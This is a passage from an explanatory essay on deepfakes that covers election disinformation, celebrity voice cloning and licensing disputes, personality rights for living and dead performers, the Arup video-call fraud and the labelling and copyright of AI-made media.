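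Outside the laboratory, people sometimes reject false claims that real evidence is AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that when the Sudanese politician Ardol dismissed an authentic recording as AI-generated, most people who commented on his post didn't believe him. They thought AI could not produce the recording's inside jokes and local jargon, and they cited his bad reputation. Only the argument from reputation will last, because AI models keep getting better at jokes and jargon.

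### Elections since the series

In May 2022 the BBC wrote that fears of a deepfake disrupting or compromising a democratic process "have not yet come to pass". In January 2024 a robocall with a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary, and the Federal Communications Commission later fined the consultant behind it $6 million. But there is still no good evidence that a deepfake has changed the result of an election. Ajder took this view in TechInformed's *Evidence that deepfakes will swing vote is still lacking*, and PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reached a similar conclusion about the 2024 American election.

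The 2026 midterms were a bigger test. In early October, Franz and Ridout (2026) reported that they had tracked $80 million of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads. Two weeks later, Rogelberg (2026) reported that campaigns had spent $137 million on AI-made ads, and that more than 70 per cent of AI campaign videos did not disclose the use of AI. These totals include ads that use AI in place of stock footage, so they don't measure how much campaigns spent on deepfakes.

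Disclosure was patchy partly because the United States has no federal rule on AI in political advertising. Sixteen states passed laws around the 2024 election, many of which require disclaimers. A disclaimer can still be nearly useless. The Express Tribune (2026) describes a realistic deepfake built around a candidate's old social media posts, with "AI-generated" in small type in the lower right-hand corner.

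James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was one of the most deepfaked candidates. A group called Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-generated videos mocking him, according to PolitiFact. In one, a lifelike Talarico stood in the street as a dishevelled preacher, wearing a sign that read "God is nonbinary". *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) covered the ads after an election that was bruising for Republicans. Talarico won, so the deepfakes didn't lose him the seat. They may still have lost him some votes, but we can't tell how many from his margin, because nobody knows what it would have been without them.

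Foreign operations are harder still to assess. The OECD's *AI-Driven Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets French Presidential Candidate* (2026) records that Storm-1516, a Russian-linked group, used deepfakes and manipulated voices against Raphaël Glucksmann, who hopes to run in the French presidential election, which is not until 2027.

*Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) documents a network of at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that used the faces of real influencers to comment on the trade war between the United States and Canada. Its operators took genuine videos, redrew the lips and added an AI voice. In one original clip, the American Ashley Hetherington talked about dating as a Christian woman; in the altered version, she appeared to discuss Canadian job losses and Alberta's referendum. The operators did not disclose the use of AI in any of the videos, and TikTok labelled only 4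 per cent of those built on real creators' footage.

Between 7 August and 4 November 2026 the network posted 3,201 videos, which had 22.1 million plays. A fabricated story about a 48-hour ultimatum from Trump accounted for 5.1 million of those plays. Play counts don't measure how many people watched, since one user can watch many videos, or whether anyone's opinion changed. To show an effect on opinion, researchers would need to compare people who saw the videos with similar people who didn't. They would also have to decide which opinion to look for, because the videos carried different messages. In one of six videos made from the same clip of the creator Andrei Jikh, he appears to say that Canada's economy is collapsing, and in another that the country is building a future beyond the United States. The network was almost certainly run from outside North America, but Steel could not establish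 its purpose.

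## Voice cloning, licensed likenesses and AI art

The influencers in those TikTok videos had not consented. In *Art and Business*, the Thursday programme, Ajder looked at companies that pay for the use of a face or voice, and at what might happen to artists once software can do some of their work.

In its description, the BBC calls commercial use "the key driving force" behind the rapid adoption of synthetic media. Its examples include advertising tailored to individual viewers, virtual influencers (computer-generated characters with social media accounts), designer clothing for virtual worlds, and start-ups that let celebrities license a synthetic copy of their image or voice. Much of the appeal is cost. An actor would need 10,000 takes to greet 10,000 customers by name, but software can produce each additional version for almost nothing. A virtual influencer saves even more, because there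 may be no performer to pay. Dazed's *Audio deepfakes are a new freaky facet of celebrity culture* quotes the company behind Marvel.ai, a voice-cloning service, promising that a celebrity could "be in multiple places at once".

This explains why companies invested, but it explains less convincingly why so many people used the technology. In *Deepfake Tools of the Trade*, Ajder and Glick (2021) attributed much of this use to easy apps such as Reface, which puts a face into an existing clip, and Wombo, which makes a portrait sing. Companies made those apps, but users mostly wanted to amuse their friends. Sexual deepfakes also had a large audience by 2019, without help from film studios or celebrity brands.

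Two of the guests, Victor Riparbelli of Synthesia and Cathy Hackl, worked in business. Synthesia's customers avoid paying for a presenter and a film crew. One customer had made the Mali video. Hackl, whom the BBC introduces as a "metaverse expert", has promoted virtual worlds in her other work and encouraged brands to sell digital goods directly to the avatars that represent people there. Corporate enthusiasm for virtual worlds faded soon after the series, but synthetic presenters became an ordinary business tool.

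### Jay-Z recites Hamlet

Ajder interviewed Vocal Synthesis, a YouTuber who cloned famous people's voices and used them to perform unlikely material. In the videos, a clone of George W. Bush's voice recited 50 Cent's "In Da Club", and a clone of Bob Dylan's sang Britney Spears. The BBC lists the interviewee as the YouTuber's "synthetic voice", an arrangement that let the YouTuber stay anonymous.

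In YR Media's *On to the Next One* (2020), the YouTuber Vocal Synthesis explained how to clone the rapper Jay-Z's voice. The YouTuber collected as many Jay-Z songs as possible, matched the audio to the lyrics, and cut passages where backing singers or other sounds overlapped with his voice. Vocal Synthesis then trained Tacotron 2, a speech generator developed by Google, on this material for six to 12 hours. The trained model could turn any typed sentence into an imitation of Jay-Z rapping it.

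In 2020 Jay-Z's company, Roc Nation, asked YouTube to remove two of the videos, in which the clone performed Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" and Billy Joel's "We Didn't Start the Fire". It complained that they infringed copyright and unlawfully used AI to impersonate its client. YouTube took the videos down, then put them back because the notices were incomplete. Vocal Synthesis had meanwhile announced the takedown in the cloned voices of Barack Obama and Donald Trump. Ajder and Glick later wrote that Google had rejected the notice, but Google said at the time that the reinstatement was temporary. No court ruled on the matter.

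The dispute ran together four questions: who owned the recordings, who controlled the voice, whether the videos deceived anyone, and whether they were parody.

Roc Nation's weakest argument was that the finished clips infringed copyright. Copyright protects a particular recording, and the videos contained no recognisable extract from a Jay-Z track. He had no claim to Shakespeare's words either, and any complaint about "We Didn't Start the Fire" was for Billy Joel's side to make. Techdirt's *Jay-Z Claims Copyright On Audio Deepfake Of Him Reciting Hamlet* doubted that Roc Nation could identify the copyrighted work at issue. The better argument is that the YouTuber copied whole songs to train the clone, which could be unlawful even if the clips were not.

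Jay-Z had a stronger claim to control his voice. American copyright law does not cover a voice, but courts have treated it as part of a person's identity. Bette Midler and Tom Waits both won lawsuits against companies that used imitators in commercials, Gobir reported in *Latest Deepfake Controversy Raises Legal And Ethical Questions In Music Industry*. But those companies were selling something, while Vocal Synthesis published for free. Jay-Z would also have had to go to court, because the takedown procedure Roc Nation used is for copyright complaints.

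Deception was not much of a problem on the channel itself. Vocal Synthesis labelled every video as speech synthesis in the title and description, and few people would believe that Jay-Z had recorded Hamlet's soliloquy. Someone could repost a clip without its label, as happened with the Putin satire, but the joke would still be fairly obvious.

Techdirt defended the clips as parody. American courts are generally more lenient toward a work that mocks its source than one that borrows the source for an unrelated joke. The parody argument is plausible for Bush's "In Da Club", where the joke depends on Bush's public image, but it is less clear that the Hamlet clip makes fun of Jay-Z in particular. Vocal Synthesis admitted knowing very little about hip-hop, and planned to clone more rappers partly because the software copied them well.

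Techdirt also pointed out that human impressionists don't go to jail. Jessica Brown, a musician who records as Money Maka, was not persuaded by the case for such clips and told Gobir that her voice was her property "whether it's copyrighted or not". Neither position seems quite right. An impressionist has to perform every line, while anyone who has a voice model can generate anything in the singer's voice. That difference matters little for a few labelled jokes but a great deal once somebody sells access to the model.

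By 2023, according to Fortune (2024), a student named Bansal was offering 3,000 voice models on subscriptions costing between £1.99 and £89.99, and said he was making "a lot" of money. The BPI, which represents the British record industry, accused companies offering such models of taking copyright works without permission.

That year an anonymous musician called Ghostwriter also released "Heart on My Sleeve", using AI to make his own vocals sound like two stars. The song was original and listeners could easily have mistaken it for a real collaboration, so the defences available to Vocal Synthesis were much weaker here. Streaming services removed it, and MusicRadar thought the most likely reason was a copyright claim from the record company Universal. Copyright was still the convenient basis for a complaint, although the obvious objection was to the imitation of the voices.

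### Consent from the living and the dead

Kelsey Farish, the media lawyer on the programme, had been working on this gap for several years. Her article *Do Deepfakes Pose a Golden Opportunity?* (2019) compared California, where people can sue over the misappropriation of their image or voice, with England, which has no general image right. According to *Common law* (Fairhurst, 2025), however, English law gives celebrities fairly strong protection against false endorsement, but gives lesser-known people little.

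Farish has since recommended contracts as a partial substitute. In Women WithAI's *The Legal Maze of AI* (2024), she explained that an actor can ask for a clause forbidding a studio to manipulate the actor's face with AI. The studio can refuse, and older contracts may not mention AI. RWK Goodman's *Whose voice is it anyway?* (2025) recounts the Scottish voiceover artist Gayanne Potter's allegation that a company used her old recordings, without her knowledge, to create "Iona", the AI announcer on ScotRail trains. Potter had agreed to make recordings but says she did not agree to this use of them.

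California has tried to deal with vague contracts. Morrison Foerster's *Digital Avatars Deep Dive Series* describes a rule against clauses that let a digital replica do work the performer would otherwise have done in person. The rule applies if the clause lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and neither a lawyer nor a union represented the performer in the negotiations. Tennessee's ELVIS Act goes further on voices, and covers distributing software whose primary purpose is to make unauthorised replicas.

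When a living performer gives informed consent, there is often little to object to. Farish's chapter in *AI and the audiovisual sector* (Baumann, Bayer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the country singer Randy Travis, who lost the ability to sing after a stroke and later let his label make a new song with a voice clone trained on his old recordings. The singer Grimes invited anyone to use her voice in return for half the royalties on successful songs.

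Living performers can also refuse, or correct a false report that they agreed. After a deepfake of Bruce Willis appeared in a Russian telecoms advert, many publications reported that he had sold the rights to a "digital twin". His representative denied it, according to *Navigating Actors' Publicity Rights in the Age of Deepfakes and A.I* (2023). Scarlett Johansson turned down requests to voice ChatGPT, then complained in 2024 that one of its voices sounded "eerily similar" to hers. OpenAI quickly disabled the voice. Farish noted that Johansson had relied on publicity rather than any legal doctrine, and most people could not get the same attention.

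A dead performer can do none of this. Advertisers used dead performers long before generative AI. A 1997 Dirt Devil commercial featured a digitally altered Fred Astaire, ten years after he died (NPR, 2025). Today advertisers often seek permission from an estate, meaning the heirs or representatives who manage a dead person's affairs. The IPKat's *Digital replicas of the dead* (2025) explains that heirs in many American states can control and profit from a dead person's image. Estates have a weaker position in Britain, although Taylor Wessing's *Controlling deepfakes* reports that advertisers there still obtained consents to have Albert Einstein promote smart meters.

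An estate's permission determines who gets paid, but it is weak evidence of what the dead person would have wanted, and can conflict with those wishes. In a lawsuit launched in 2019, a film company claimed that Peter Cushing had made an agreement shortly before his death restricting the use of special effects to recreate him. The makers of the *Star Wars* film *Rogue One* had recreated him with his estate's permission, and argued that his original *Star Wars* contract meant they did not need it. TechSpot's *Disney faces lawsuit over CGI recreation of Peter Cushing in Rogue One* covers the case.

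It can even be unclear whether an estate agreed. The director of *Roadrunner*, a documentary about the chef Anthony Bourdain, generated Bourdain's voice reading a despairing email and said he had permission from Bourdain's widow, which she denied. Bourdain had at least written the email, but an advert can make a dead actor recommend a product that did not exist in his lifetime. It seems reasonable to demand better evidence of the actor's wishes before allowing that.

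Estates are more useful for stopping abuse. In October 2025 people used Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to make racist videos of Martin Luther King Jr. OpenAI and King's estate then announced in a joint statement that the company had paused depictions of him, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Deepfakes of the deceased*. If King had had no heirs or representatives, nobody would have had much standing to complain.

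The legal scholar Bosher proposes that Britain introduce an automatic personality right lasting until 70 years after death, with exceptions for free expression. People could not waive the right, which might also protect performers from signing everything away in their first contract. According to Macfarlanes' *Protect yourself at all times*, the government acknowledged gaps in the law in its report of 18 March 2026, but committed only to exploring further protections, potentially including a new right.

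### Stolen voices and the Arup fraud

Fraudsters use the same technology to imitate people without their consent. In its description of Wednesday's programme, the BBC warned of "a new wave of fraud" using stolen faces, voices and bodies. In January 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost HK$200 million, about $26 million, to a fraud of this kind.

Lancaster University's forensic linguistics podcast, *Bot or Not?*, recounts the fraud against Arup. An employee in Hong Kong received an email that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in London, asking for help with a confidential task. The employee was suspicious until a video meeting where the officer and several other familiar colleagues seemed to be present. They told the employee to make 15 transfers to five bank accounts, then followed up by email, instant message and one-to-one video call. The employee eventually grew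 worried and wrote to London, but by then the money had gone.

The meeting was brief, and the employee had to do little except give an introduction and listen, which probably helped the criminals. People notice a one-second pause in conversation, so it is hard to type replies for a cloned voice to speak. Criminals can avoid this problem by impersonating a senior executive who gives orders and ends the call, or by using software that converts a live speaker's voice into someone else's.

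The Arup theft was large, but one case does not show that such thefts are widespread. It belongs to a family of fraud called business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as a boss or supplier. The FBI put American losses from this fraud at about $2.8 billion in 2024, a total that includes many thefts that needed only an email. The figure indicates how much money is within reach of someone with a good clone, but it doesn't measure losses from cloning.

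People are not good at detecting voice clones by ear. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid asked participants to judge whose voice they were hearing and whether it was real. Participants thought that a clone and the real voice belonged to the same person about 80 per cent of the time. They correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would have been right half the time. An employee taking orders from a finance director would probably do worse, having had no warning to listen for a fake. At Arup, the request seemed strange enough to raise suspicion, but it was a check through a separate channel that exposed the fraud, and the same check before the first transfer would have prevented the loss.

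### Labels, artists and ownership in 2026

The programme also asked whether synthetic creations should carry labels. The European Union now generally requires them for deepfakes. Baumann and colleagues point out that the AI Act's definition covers objects and places as well as people, so a realistic copy of a real street in a film could count. An invented influencer may not need a label because she resembles no existing person. The Act separately requires providers to mark AI output in a machine-readable format, but someone viewing an advert would not see that mark. Benabou (2026), in *Deepfakes and Private Rights in the Perspective of EU Law*, calls the disclosure obligation "so far limited". China also imposes transparency duties, though DLA Piper (2026) notes that China's approach focuses on public order, whereas European countries start from individual rights.

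Artists disagree about whether to label deepfakes. Stephanie Lepp, who made deepfakes of powerful men confronting their own behaviour, used watermarks and disclaimers because she thought the videos could move people even if they knew the footage was fake. Bill Posters, one of the artists behind *Spectre*, thought that introductory text weakened the effect. *Welcome to Chechnya*, a documentary about persecuted LGBTQ+ people, offers a compromise. It replaced 23 people's faces with those of volunteers, and a slight halo around each head let viewers know the faces were altered without interrupting the story.

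The risk to artists depends on the kind of work. Farish said in 2024 that filmmakers feared a flood of cheap content and the loss of jobs for editors, colourists and extras. A producer she quoted replied that everyone would be out of work if the industry could not make films on smaller budgets. These are predictions from people in the business, not measurements of lost income. The risk seems greatest where customers don't much care who is performing, as with train announcements, and lower for a star like Jay-Z, whose fans want to hear him in particular. Unions have won some control. American screenwriters covered by the Writers Guild agreement, for example, need the producer's permission to use AI.

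Sometimes nobody owns the copyright in AI-made art. Baumann and colleagues explain that protection depends on the human contribution, so an artist who substantially shapes or edits the result has a better claim than someone who types a short prompt. In March 2025, an American appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work must have a human author to qualify for copyright. An advertiser that generates a whole campaign with little human input may therefore be unable to stop a rival from copying the pictures.
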